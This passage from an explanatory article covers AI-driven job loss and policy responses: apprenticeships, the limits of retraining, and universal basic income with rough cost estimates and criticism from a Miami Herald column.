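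The Trump administration favours apprenticeships, which might suit that graduate better because they combine training with a first job. Sonderling told Axios that the country has 530,000 registered apprentices, about half the administration's goal. He expects AI to assist workers and create more jobs than it destroys.

People who expect AI to do nearly all work more cheaply than humans have good reason to find retraining inadequate. Retraining helps when it leads to a job that AI doesn't threaten, and in that scenario few such jobs would pay well. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs argued in 2022 that if wages fell a long way, societies would need to distribute income through benefits or widely shared ownership of capital. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is the best-known version. A column in the Miami Herald calls it one of the technology industry's default answers and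 objects that it requires a lot of faith in policymakers. The column also criticizes advice that workers should acquire "AI fluency" and human qualities such as creativity, which it describes as a list of desirable traits rather than a plan for anyone who has been laid off.

A universal payment of $1,000 a month to about 265 million American adults would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, before taxes recovered any of it. Paying the same amount to only the 3.3 million most vulnerable workers would cost about $40 billion, and to everyone in the most exposed quarter about $416 billion. While unemployment is low, the universal payment would go mostly to people who still have jobs or do not want one. It becomes easier to justify and fund if AI makes the economy much richer while wages fall, but a government would then need to tax the owners of AI and data centres instead of relying on wage taxes.
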